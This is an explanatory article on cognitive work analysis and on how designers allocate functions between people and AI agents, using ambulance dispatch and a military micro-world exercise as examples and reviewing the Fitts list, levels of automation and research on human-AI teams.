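# Cognitive work analysis and the allocation of functions between people and AI agents

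## What are function allocation and cognitive work analysis?

Function allocation is the design decision about which people or machines perform each function of a system. Cognitive work analysis is a family of methods for describing what a system of people and machines must do, and within what limits, before designers make that decision. Both belong to human factors, the study of how people work with technology and with each other, and both predate the AI systems designers now apply them to.

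In an ambulance control room, for example, dispatchers judge how urgent each call is and send crews. Suppose the service buys an AI agent that can listen to calls, track vehicles and send instructions to drivers. The service must then decide who should rank the emergencies. The agent could rank every call, propose a ranking for a dispatcher to confirm, take over only when the queue grows too long, or leave the ranking to people and look for calls they have missed.

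A function is something a system has to accomplish to serve its purpose, whoever does it. In ambulance dispatch, one function is deciding which emergency comes first. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), which uses dispatch as its example, lists others, including assessing emergencies, assigning vehicles, planning routes and driving. A task is a piece of work that someone does at a particular moment in performing a function, such as asking a caller whether the patient is breathing. Writers in the field do not always distinguish between the two terms. An actor is any person or machine that can perform some of the work, such as the dispatcher, the driver or the software. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, software or equipment. A program that only turns callers' speech into text would be an actor but not an AI agent.

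Emergency services are already making allocations of this kind. Carey (December 2026) reported in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought it should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. New Orleans's 911 agency has gone a little further by letting an AI tool answer calls, but only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported (TechSpot, *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*, 2026). If the tool determines that the caller means the same crash, it can give an update. Otherwise, it routes the call to a person.

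In New Orleans, the function of finding out what a caller is reporting goes to software in one narrow situation and to a person in all others. The agency had to define that situation as well as choose the actor for it.

Taskwork is the work itself, such as questioning callers, ranking emergencies and driving. Teamwork is the extra work of coordinating the actors who share it, such as arranging a handover. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a critical review, treats teamwork as a product of dividing taskwork among several actors, because somebody then has to coordinate them, and that coordination consists of further functions. On this view, each actor must be able to perform every function it receives, including teamwork, and to manage the whole set together. For example, a call-taker who can question callers and can check an agent's rankings may not be able to do both in a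 busy hour.

### The joint cognitive system

Even if an agent ranks calls very well, the control room could do worse than before, for instance because dispatchers cannot tell when a ranking is wrong. A designer therefore needs a way to judge the people and the machine together. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering, provided a way to do this with their idea of a joint cognitive system.

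Their definition starts from the single cognitive system, which their 2005 book describes as a system that can change its behaviour in the light of experience so as to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy is disorder, so an anti-entropic end is to keep things in order when they would otherwise become disordered. In the handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter says more simply that a cognitive system can control what it does. The definition does not depend on what happens inside a mind or a processor, so a person qualifies, and so do some machines and whole organisations.

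A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines treated as one unit and judged by how well they stay in control of their work together. Baxter explains that a person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, as is a group of two or more people, but a person alone is not. Hollnagel and Woods count any artefact designed for a specific use as a machine, so their definition, read literally, includes a dispatcher with a paper map. In practice, researchers concentrate on harder cases, where getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or events run at a pace the user does not set. Dispatch with an AI agent has all three features.

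The unit's boundary depends on its purpose and the analyst's question. If the question is whether calls receive the right priority, the unit might include the call-takers, the agent and their screens. If the question is whether help reaches patients in time, the unit must also include the drivers, since a driver may meet a blocked road that nobody in the control room knows about.

Hollnagel and Woods prefer the term "co-agency" to "interaction" for the relation between the people and the machines inside the boundary. A hypothetical case from *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* shows why the term might be useful. Two emergency calls are open, one for a fractured leg and one for a heart attack. The software assigns the nearest ambulance with a first-aid crew to the leg and the nearest one whose crew can perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation to the heart attack. That plan is acceptable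 on a busy night, but on a quieter one a dispatcher sees that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there, so that the first-aid crew can do what it can until the other arrives. Because the software found the vehicles and the dispatcher changed the plan, it would be odd to evaluate either separately. In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, Xu and Gao (2024) apply the concept directly to AI, describing a human-AI team as a joint cognitive system of two cooperating cognitive agents.

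### Where cognitive work analysis came from

Designers can evaluate the joint cognitive system. A different group developed cognitive work analysis out of an earlier concern about nuclear reactors.

In the early 1960s, Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark were studying the reliability of reactor equipment to support the country's plans for nuclear power. According to Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (2011), they found that they could design extremely reliable hardware but that accidents still occurred. So they examined accident records, 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport, and found that human error accounted for roughly three quarters of them.

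The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that the designers could not have anticipated. Stricter procedures were therefore unlikely to help, because nobody could have written instructions for these situations in advance. In nearly all the cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system at the time.

This left the question of what to show people when one cannot know which situation they will face. In the 1970s Rasmussen and a colleague, Jensen, asked six professional technicians to talk aloud while they traced faults in eight types of electronic instrument. They recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. Together with a similar study at a power plant and other researchers' work on problem solving, the recordings showed that people moved back and forth between thinking about what the equipment was for and thinking about its physical parts,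 and between the whole and single components. Their paths varied from case to case, but Naikar reports that all of them fitted on one map of the system, laid out by level of purpose and level of detail. Such a map could in principle help people trace a fault that nobody had seen before.

Rasmussen's first book on these ideas appeared in 1986. By 1990 the group's studies had spread well beyond reactors. *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis* (Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt, 1990) drew on process plants, electronic maintenance workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies. *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1994), by Rasmussen, Annelise Mark Pejtersen and L. P. Goodstein, and Kim Vicente's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999) later became the standard accounts. Vicente's book presented some thirty years of Risø work in a form suited to teaching, and its publisher summarizes the aim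 as "designing for adaptation".

Adaptation here means that workers change what they do, or who does it, to suit the situation. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, explain why the framework emphasises it. Unanticipated events pose the greatest threat to systems such as hospitals and power plants. Designers cannot prepare a solution for an event they did not foresee, and workers cannot recall one from experience, so the workers have to finish the design, as Rasmussen and Goodstein put it. Even organisations with extensive rules depend on this. One large fire department's procedure forbade crews to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter there described a fire at which crews did this as their main tactic. The department considered such departures legitimate as long as they served its goals and were unlikely to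 hurt anyone. Workers also make smaller adjustments of this kind every day, without an emergency.

### How work should be done, is done and could be done

To support work that nobody has yet seen, a designer needs more than a description of what people do now or what a manual tells them to do. Rasmussen and Vicente therefore separated three ways of analysing work, which are easiest to tell apart in a small example, such as getting an ambulance to a patient.

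A normative analysis covers how the crew should make the journey, which here means following the fastest route that the software displays. A descriptive analysis covers how crews actually make it, based on which roads they took last year, including when they ignored the software. A formative analysis covers how they could make it. The analyst identifies the limits that any workable journey must stay within, such as how soon the patient needs help, what ground the vehicle can cross, which roads are open and what damage the service will tolerate on the way.

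In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, an ambulance driver meets a blocked road beside a golf course and drives around the obstruction across the grass. The golf course isn't on any route plan, and if no crew has crossed it before, it isn't in any record of past journeys either. But crossing it is within the limits if the emergency is serious enough, and a designer who had worked from the limits could have built a navigation system that works out new directions from wherever the ambulance ends up.

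Such limits are called constraints, which Naikar defines as limits on behaviour that actors must respect if the system is to perform effectively. Some constraints are limits on what is possible. For example, an ambulance cannot cross a river without a bridge. Others are limits on what is acceptable given the system's purpose, so the driver may not go through the golfers. Many journeys satisfy these constraints, and the analyst deliberately does not choose among them. The abstract of *Cognitive work analysis across system life cycle* describes the result as boundaries on reasonable ways of working, "without explicitly identifying specific sequences of actions".

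Formative analysis aims at two kinds of independence that the other approaches lack. One is event-independence, which means that the analysis holds whatever happens. An event-dependent analysis fits only the occasions that the analyst watched or imagined. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation aboard the US Navy ship *Palau*, made a detailed step-by-step record of how the crew fixed the ship's position. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* points out that this record probably fits only the instance he wrote down. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, Hutchins saw the crew organise the same job very differently. The job's purpose and most of the resources for doing it had not changed, and a formative analyst would have modelled those.

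Device-independence is the same idea applied to tools. A description of how dispatchers work is partly a description of their current software, including habits that exist only because of it, such as copying an address from one screen to another. A designer who built an AI agent from that description could end up automating the copying. The agent would also change how the dispatchers work, so the description would soon be out of date and the analyst would have to start again. Normative analyses are also tied to particular conditions and tools. For example, an instruction to follow the displayed route works only if the day is ordinary and there is a routing program.

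In 2023 *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* called these dependences especially troublesome for AI, because analysts had had few chances to watch people work with it. They now have more. By August 2026 the New Orleans tool had been in service for about two years, and an observer there could learn a lot. But the lessons would concern call-takers working alongside one tool that screens duplicate crash reports under one activation rule, a much narrower job than that of an agent that ranks every emergency in the city.

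### The five parts

Cognitive work analysis sorts the constraints on work into five kinds and examines each in turn, starting with the setting of the work and moving towards the actors who do it.

1. In work domain analysis, the analyst models the system's purposes, values, functions and resources (saving lives, say, and the ambulances available for it) without reference to tasks or actors.
2. In control task analysis, also called activity analysis, the analyst states what must be done in situations that recur, such as two emergencies arriving together, without saying how or by whom.
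3. In strategies analysis, the analyst sets out the different ways in which an activity could be carried out, including ways that people now avoid because they take too much effort.
4. In social organisation and cooperation analysis, the analyst asks which actors could do which work and how they would coordinate.
5. In competencies analysis, the analyst asks what abilities people and machines need in order to meet the demands found in the other four parts.

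The analyst considers particular actors only in the fourth part. In the first three, the analyst makes no assumption about whether people or machines do the work, or how many of them there are. The analyst therefore describes what ranking the emergencies involves before deciding who ranks them.

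## Why not give each task to whoever is better at it?

A quicker method would be to test the dispatchers and the agent at ranking emergencies and give the job to whichever does better. Research on function allocation began with the best-known version of this idea. Ten psychologists set it out while planning research on air traffic control for the US National Research Council's Committee on Aviation Psychology (1951). Paul Fitts edited their report, and its comparison of humans and machines became known as the Fitts list.

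### The Fitts list

| People appeared to be better at | Machines appeared to be better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
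| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
| Reasoning inductively, from many cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

If one takes the Fitts list literally, machines get every function they perform better and the human operator gets the rest (De Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*).

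The psychologists compared people only with "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They based some of the comparisons on experiments but admitted that others were little better than informed opinion. They also listed considerations they had not dealt with, such as cost, training and the loss of rarely used skills.

### The decision space

A person does not necessarily do well what a machine does badly. Both can sort objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many values against one another. These examples come from *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* (1983), which contains the most developed form of the comparison between people and machines. Pulliam, Price and colleagues wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and engineers usually cite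 it as NUREG/CR-3331.

Pulliam and colleagues rate how well a person would perform each function and how well a machine would. They plot each function on a chart, with human performance running from left to right and machine performance from bottom to top. The chart has six regions, labelled using U for unacceptable, P for preferred, h for human and a for automation.

| Region | Expected performance | Allocation |
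|---|---|---|
| Ua | The machine is unacceptable | To a person, by default |
| Uh | The person is unacceptable | To a machine |
| Uah | Both are unacceptable | Redesign the function, or keep it only as a last resort |
| Ph | Both are acceptable, but the person is much better | To a person, unless something else overrides this |
| Pa | Both are acceptable, but the machine is much better | Ordinarily to a machine |
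| Pha | Both are acceptable and the difference is small | Decide by cost, workers' preferences or proven design experience |

Two invented functions from the ambulance control room illustrate this. One is knowing where forty ambulances are at all times. Satellite positioning does this well, but a dispatcher using only a radio would soon lose track of some. If the service finds that unacceptable, the function falls in Uh and goes to the machine. The other function is getting an address out of a panicking caller. If experienced call-takers are excellent at this and the service thinks its new agent is adequate but clearly worse, the function falls in Ph and goes to a person. If a trial later convinced the service that the agent was nearly as good, the point would move up into Pha, and the service could decide by cost or by what the call-takers wanted.

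Neither axis of the chart has numbers. Each rating combines many variables and is a forecast about a system not yet built. Pulliam and colleagues found standard performance data for physical skills but almost none for thinking, so they relied on expert judgement. They made the chart one step in a longer cycle. Designers propose an allocation and then check, among other things, whether people can meet its demands, whether the cost is acceptable, whether operators will still understand what the plant is doing, and whether the job is satisfying. If the proposal fails, they revise it.

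The approach still has official standing. According to *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), the main technical basis for the commission's 2012 guidance on reviewing allocations in nuclear plants is a literature review from 1983.

### Levels of automation

So far each function has gone either to a person or to a machine, but many designs fall between the two. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) supplied a scale for these designs in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator on the surface might steer every movement or leave some of the work to a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the scale its standard form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Its ten levels, applied to choosing an ambulance for a call, are as follows.

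1. The machine gives no help, and the dispatcher chooses.
2. The machine lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It sends the ambulance it has suggested if the dispatcher approves.
6. It gives the dispatcher a limited time to veto the choice before it sends the ambulance.
7. It sends the ambulance and then informs the dispatcher.
8. It sends the ambulance and informs the dispatcher only if asked.
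9. It sends the ambulance and informs the dispatcher only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the dispatcher.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four types of function that a designer can place on the scale: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system can be at a different level for each. For instance, an ambulance service could fully automate tracking vehicles and predicting journey times, stop at level 4 for choosing the ambulance, and leave a dispatcher to instruct the crew.

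This separation matters because the effects on people differ. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people out of touch with events, when it helps them understand the situation. AI that takes over a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, leaves people most out of touch.

### People get what is left over

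If each task literally goes to whoever is better at it, a person's job is whatever the engineers did not automate. Critics call this leftover allocation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how the designer sees the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator, but still leaves that person the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks may have nothing else in common, and nobody has checked whether one person can do them all or would want to.

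An older argument is that the set of tasks left to people must also keep shrinking. As de Winter and Dodou recount, critics from the 1960s onwards pointed out that once someone can describe a task exactly, an engineer can build a machine to do it. Comparing people and machines in terms that suit machines will therefore eventually favour machines. Fitts himself recognised this, writing in 1962 that if we cannot build a machine that matches a person at some function, that simply shows our ignorance of psychology.

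De Winter and Dodou answer that the list credits people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody at the time could describe mechanically. That reply was fair for 1951, but it makes people's share of the work depend on which abilities engineers have not yet reproduced in machines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* notes that AI and adaptive systems now match or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human, and asks whether such lists still have a role.

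The 1951 psychologists recommended that human tasks be active and intrinsically interesting. But those are properties of a whole job, and a designer who compares performance one function at a time has no step for considering them.

### Watching the machine

When a machine takes over a function, someone usually has to watch the machine. This leftover task does not appear on any list of the original work, and people do it badly. Fitts's group had already told the NRC Committee on Aviation Psychology this, citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance. They wrote that people with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They thought that machines should generally monitor people, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

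Bainbridge added several difficulties, which she called ironies. The operator is there to take over when the automation fails, but loses the necessary skill by not using it. The failures are likely to be the unusual cases, so the operator needs more skill than before. And when a designer automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and use more information, the operator is expected to check that decision but cannot do so in time.

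Pulliam and colleagues describe how this could happen in a reactor. A device keeps the coolant in one vessel at a set level. When a small leak starts, the device replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, so the operator may notice nothing. When the alarms finally sound, the operator orders more coolant from reserves that are already empty. The device worked correctly throughout, and the operator's response would have been sensible if the device had not been there.

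Experiments with simulated tasks support this. The National Academies committee describes what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves the joint performance of people and machines while the automation works, but may worsen it when the automation fails. Intermediate automation gives people a better grasp of events than full automation does, but generally not enough to solve the problem. Clearer displays help only once the person is looking at them, and services often buy automation so that people can attend to something else.

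Approval has a similar problem. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* points out that Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. If a dispatcher cannot judge an agent's ranking before the ambulance has to leave, their approval adds little, even if the design is nominally at level 5.

### Automation changes the work

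Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the comparison itself in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA, from "men are better at, machines are better at", is a common nickname for the Fitts list. They rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". A designer who relies on that idea expects to replace a person with a machine in one role and leave everything else as it was. Dekker and Woods argued that the machine creates new work and new ways to fail, often ones that nobody expected.

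Even a simple piece of equipment can serve functions that nobody has listed. When Fitts's group visited American air traffic control centres, many controllers complained about new boards for displaying the progress of flights. In most centres, the layout kept assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so they could no longer help with much of the work or learn the controller's job by watching. The psychologists expected that the government might soon have to open special schools to train controllers. Comparing how well the old and new boards displayed flights would not have revealed these problems, because nobody had listed training as one of the old board's functions.

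The same could happen in the ambulance control room. If new dispatchers learn to judge urgency by ranking ordinary calls, an agent that ranks those calls for them will leave them unprepared for the hard ones it passes on. Over time, this allocation would make the service's measurements of how well dispatchers rank calls inaccurate.

Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should stop asking who does what and ask how to make automated systems good team players. The first half of this goes too far, because someone still has to decide whether the agent may send an ambulance without asking. De Winter and Dodou cite a similar reply from Gavan Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon an interest in function allocation. But Dekker and Woods's criticism does establish that a comparison made before the machine is in use may be wrong afterwards.

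### One person, one machine and one task

The Fitts list and the levels of automation both cover one person, one machine and one task. A control room has several dispatchers, drivers and pieces of software, and a change to one task affects the rest. An agent might rank calls at level 5 and assign vehicles at level 7, but these levels don't specify what should happen when a dispatcher changes the ranking after the agent has sent the vehicles.

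Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, make a related complaint about the methods that followed the Fitts list and NUREG/CR-3331. Nearly all of these methods rate people and machines individually, then assume that the people will work well as a team. But a group may perform far below its members' ratings if they do not trust one another or if they communicate badly under time pressure. Automation can also disrupt a team, because software has no sense of responsibility and does not respond to good leadership. Joe and colleagues base their argument on general research on teams and do not test any allocations.

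The scale also assumes, at every level above the first, that the machine can come up with sound options by itself. In a 2018 study of scheduling for military transport, Emilie Roth and her colleagues found that the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. It worked better to let the planners adjust the settings the machine used to generate options and add options of their own. They then considered a wider range of schedules than they might have found alone. That arrangement is hard to place on the scale because the person and the machine were both generating options. A later section covers how people and machines can share or exchange work as circumstances change.

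### What the defenders say

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises the comparison but accepts that designers must consider the strengths and limitations of people and machines, citing Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) in support. In their review of allocation methods, Roth and colleagues advise designers to analyse the demands of the work, explore different ways of distributing it, examine how the actors will depend on one another in routine and unexpected conditions, and weigh the alternatives. Strengths matter at several of these steps, since a distribution that gives someone an impossible function is useless. But the analysis of the work comes first, because the service can't compare who is better at a function until someone has decided what the functions are.

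David Kaber and Mica Endsley have defended levels of automation against the charge that the scales are unscientific and fix the allocation in advance. According to the National Academies committee, they reply that the scales give a precise meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous", let experimenters measure how different arrangements affect people, and allow the level to change during the work. These are good reasons to keep the scale as a vocabulary and a research tool, but they do not provide a way to coordinate several people and machines.

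De Winter and Dodou offer the fullest defence of the Fitts list. They treat it as a scientific theory and judge it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They argue that it does well on all six because it captures the main regularity of automation, that engineers automate what machines do better. Models with more variables tend to apply only to narrow cases, and many have not been tested outside a laboratory. De Winter and Dodou also show that the 1951 report anticipated many later objections, including those about poor monitoring and loss of skill.

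I'd be wary of one step here, they might be right about the theory without helping a designer.

By one account, the Fitts list helps explain allocations that engineers have already made but doesn't help them make new ones. Engineers may well automate whatever machines do better and still leave the operator with a bad job. Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

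Designers often hope to avoid the choice by having a person and an AI system do the task together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how well this had worked, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. The studies measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

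On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. But people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Combinations showed losses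 on decision tasks and did significantly better on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from creative tasks.

For a single decision that an AI system makes better than people do, these results favour the literal Fitts rule over having the AI advise and a person decide. They provide much less evidence on how to divide up a larger piece of work, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Short experiments also cannot show whether people lose their skills over months of relying on a system.

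The results concern AI systems from before mid-2023, and results for newer ones may differ in either direction. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, reviewed 17 more closely related studies but grouped them by theme without pooling their results, so their review cannot settle the question. One theme was that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses, which is close to what Fitts's group had in mind in 1951.

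## How does cognitive work analysis describe work before assigning it to anyone?

Designers need a list of functions before they can allocate them. The first three parts of cognitive work analysis produce this list without copying it from current practice. *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to the Design of Rapidly Reconfigurable Interfaces* (Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates the whole framework on an exercise small enough to follow from start to finish.

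The exercise is a micro-world, a simplified version of real work that researchers can set up and vary. It takes place in an urban area of about 20 hectares that contains hidden targets. Only reconnaissance units called sensors can detect the targets, which they do by sweeping the area, and only units called effecters can attend to the targets found. Sensors can report to commanders, who then issue orders, or directly to effecters. Everyone has a computer or a handheld device.

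The UK Ministry of Defence partly funded the work, and the researchers sometimes write "neutralise" instead of "attend to", but they meant the exercise to represent civilian command and control as well. Ambulance dispatch follows much the same steps, in which somebody learns of an emergency, somebody judges how urgent it is, and somebody goes to it. The paper demonstrates a method and does not measure how well teams performed.

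### The abstraction hierarchy

Work domain analysis comes first. Its diagram, the abstraction hierarchy, has five levels.

| Level | What it contains | Examples from the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The reason the system exists | Finding and attending to targets in the area |
| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress towards the purpose | Getting orders to effecters quickly, finishing quickly, reducing the threat quickly, making few errors |
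| Purpose-related functions | What the system must do to achieve its purpose | Communicating a target's position, communicating its threat, prioritising targets |
| Object-related processes | What the physical objects can do | Capturing a location, capturing images, transmitting data |
| Physical objects | The equipment and other resources | GPS devices, walkie-talkies, maps, web cameras |

Older texts call the lower four levels abstract function, generalised function, physical function and physical form.

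Cognitive work analysis distinguishes the purposes of a system from the goals of the actors in it. A goal is a state that an actor wants to reach at a particular time, such as getting to the target behind the church in the next five minutes. Purposes hardly change, so the top level of the hierarchy, which describes them, still applies on a day when every goal is new.

Naikar and her colleagues published questions that help analysts fill in each level. At the top level, the analyst asks why the system exists and what needs it satisfies. At the level below, the analyst asks how anyone could tell whether the system was succeeding. At the bottom, the analyst lists the objects and asks what each can do. Jenkins's doctoral thesis, which uses the same exercise, recommends working from both ends towards the middle, because people usually know what a system is for and what equipment it has, and the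 hard part is connecting the two. Experts in the work then check every link and the places where the analyst has drawn none.

Analysts test a link by taking any item as the "what" and asking why the system needs it and how the system can do it. The items linked to it on the level above should answer the "why", and those on the level below should answer the "how". Jenkins and colleagues apply this test to capturing a location, one of the object-related processes. The system needs to capture locations to work out where targets are and to prioritise them. It can capture locations using GPS devices and sensors.

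If an item has nothing above it, either the system doesn't need it or the analyst has overlooked a function. If it has nothing below it, the analyst hasn't yet found a way to do it. The links also help when something breaks, even if nobody foresaw the fault when drawing them. Suppose the GPS devices stop working between tall buildings. A commander can read down from "capture location" to see that the sensors remain a possible source, and read up to see that the fault threatens the ranking of targets as well as the reports of where they are.

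A link in an abstraction hierarchy shows that one thing makes another possible. For example, the line between a GPS device and capturing a location means that the device makes this possible, without specifying whether or when anyone should use it. Hierarchical task analysis, an older and widely used method, instead breaks a goal down into the actions that achieve it.

Analysts often add a second dimension, which runs from the whole system through its subsystems to single components. Together, the two dimensions form an abstraction-decomposition space. In the exercise, most items fall along its diagonal, because the purpose belongs to the whole system and the physical objects are components.

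### People at the bottom of the diagram

The bottom level of the exercise's hierarchy also includes the sensors, the effecters and the commander. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that work domain analysis makes no reference to actors. An earlier paper by Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues, *Cognitive Work Analysis of a Sensor to Effecter System*, states that the level contains all of the equipment and actors. Naikar's list of questions also allows for this, because it includes staff among a system's physical resources.

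The practice is defensible because a sensor appears in the diagram as a resource with certain abilities, much as a vehicle would, and the diagram assigns nobody to prioritising targets. But the rules of the exercise already fixed who detects targets and who attends to them, so the hierarchy is less open than a designer would want at the start of a real project. If the designer could still replace human sensors with camera drones, the bottom level would have to change, but the purpose, the measures and the purpose-related functions could stay the same.

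Jenkins's thesis uses this property to compare the British military's paper-based way of running its field headquarters with the digital system that was replacing it, during a three-week trial. A task-by-task comparison would have been misleading, because the digital system allowed people to do things they could not do on paper. The upper four levels of a single hierarchy did not depend on either set of equipment, so experts could rate both systems against the same items. Their ratings suggested that the digital system helped people manage a battle almost solely because it came with secure voice radio, and that the computer terminals added little. These were opinions from a limited trial without tight controls, but they attributed the benefit to one component, which an overall score could not have done.

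Researchers have disagreed about how widely the hierarchy applies beyond process plants, where it originated. Wong and colleagues argued in 1998 that it suited systems governed by physical laws but not those governed by people's intentions. Hajdukiewicz and colleagues replied a year later with two counterexamples, military command and ambulance dispatch, and suggested that Wong's group had drawn the boundary of its system in the wrong place. The counterexamples show that analysts can build hierarchies for such systems, but Naikar and Sanderson found that separating lasting means from mere actions takes considerably more effort there, because no law of physics determines how an ambulance service sets its priorities.

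### Nearest first or most dangerous first

The measures on the second level can conflict. Jenkins and colleagues describe one effecter with several targets. Visiting them by location shortens the route, so the effecter finishes sooner, but it may leave the most dangerous target until last. Visiting them in order of threat deals with the danger sooner but lengthens the route.

Some invented distances show the size of the conflict. An effecter stands in a long, straight street with three targets. The least dangerous is 100 metres east, a more dangerous one is 200 metres east, and the most dangerous is 300 metres west. If the effecter always goes to the nearest remaining target, it travels 700 metres and reaches the most dangerous target last. If it goes from the most to the least dangerous, it reaches the most dangerous target after 300 metres but travels 900 metres in total.

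Both orders serve the system's purpose, and the hierarchy does not determine which is better. That depends on how much extra time a faster reduction in danger is worth, which may vary from day to day. This is useful to know before allocating the function of prioritising targets. Software that minimised distance would be quick and accurate, but it would also fix a trade-off between time and danger that the designer may not have noticed.

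Speed can also conflict with accuracy, because careful planning takes time. Jenkins and colleagues treat this as an assumption, and it may not hold for a machine that plans in a fraction of a second.

### What can happen where

Critics have questioned the practical value of an abstraction hierarchy because it contains no events or tasks. Jenkins and colleagues respond that most analysts stop after this first part of cognitive work analysis and never reach the parts that would help them.

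Control task analysis adds activity to the description of the work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that activity needs separate treatment because the analyst can specify it only for situations that recur, where the goals can be established. In an unforeseen situation, the actors must first work out what their goals are, so the analyst can describe only the space in which they will act.

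Naikar, Moylan and Pearce developed the contextual activity template, a grid with work situations along the top and work functions down the side. Situations usually differ by place or time. Jenkins and colleagues chose three that differ by place: in the field during the search, at the command centre, and in the field dealing with a target. Their six functions resemble those in the middle of the hierarchy.

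Each function has a circle in its row. A dashed box around the circle covers every situation where the function can occur, and a bar covers those where it typically occurs. In the exercise, location restricts only two of the functions.

| Function | Does it depend on place? |
|---|---|
| Recording a target's type and location | Yes, it can occur only in the field, during the search |
| Calculating the target's threat | No, though it typically occurs in the field, during the search |
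| Prioritising the targets | No |
| Assigning a target to an effecter | No |
| Selecting which target to attend to | No |
| Attending to the target | Yes, it can occur only in the field, where the target is |

The difference between the box and the bar matters most in the second row. The dashed box shows that threat doesn't have to be calculated during the search, although someone who watched the exercise might conclude that it does, because that is when people calculated it. A sensor could send a plain description to the command centre, and a person or machine at a desk could do the calculation.

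With only three situations, the template still comes close to identifying the actors, because the rules make the unit searching for targets in the field a sensor. Situations and actors are more clearly separate in mission planning for military helicopters, which Jenkins's thesis also analyses. The situations there include being on the ground and being in the air, and several different people may be present on the ground.

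### From detection to action

The template shows where a function can occur but not what it involves. Analysts describe what it involves with Rasmussen's decision ladder, a sequence of steps that goes up one side and down the other. The steps on the left are for finding out what is happening, those at the top are for weighing what to do about it, and those on the right are for planning the response and carrying it out.

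Boxes on the ladder stand for data-processing steps, in which someone or something works on information, and circles stand for the resulting states of knowledge. Jenkins and colleagues pair them for the exercise as follows.

| Data-processing step | State of knowledge that results |
|---|---|
| Search for possible targets | Whether there are targets nearby |
| Record a target's type and location | What the target can do and where it is |
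| Calculate its threat | What its abilities and position imply |
| Calculate its priority | How it ranks against the other targets |
| Evaluate the effects of attending to it | What those effects would be |
| Decide whether it needs attention | Whether to attend to it |
| Assign an effecter | Which effecter is responsible |
| Select the target to attend to | Which target comes next |

After that, the effecter attends to the target.

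Steps and states need separate symbols because different processes can lead to the same knowledge. An experienced sensor might glance at a target and recognise it as dangerous, a novice might look it up in a table, and a program might compute a score from its type and position. All three produce a judgement of the target's threat, and whoever sets the priorities can use it without knowing how it was reached.

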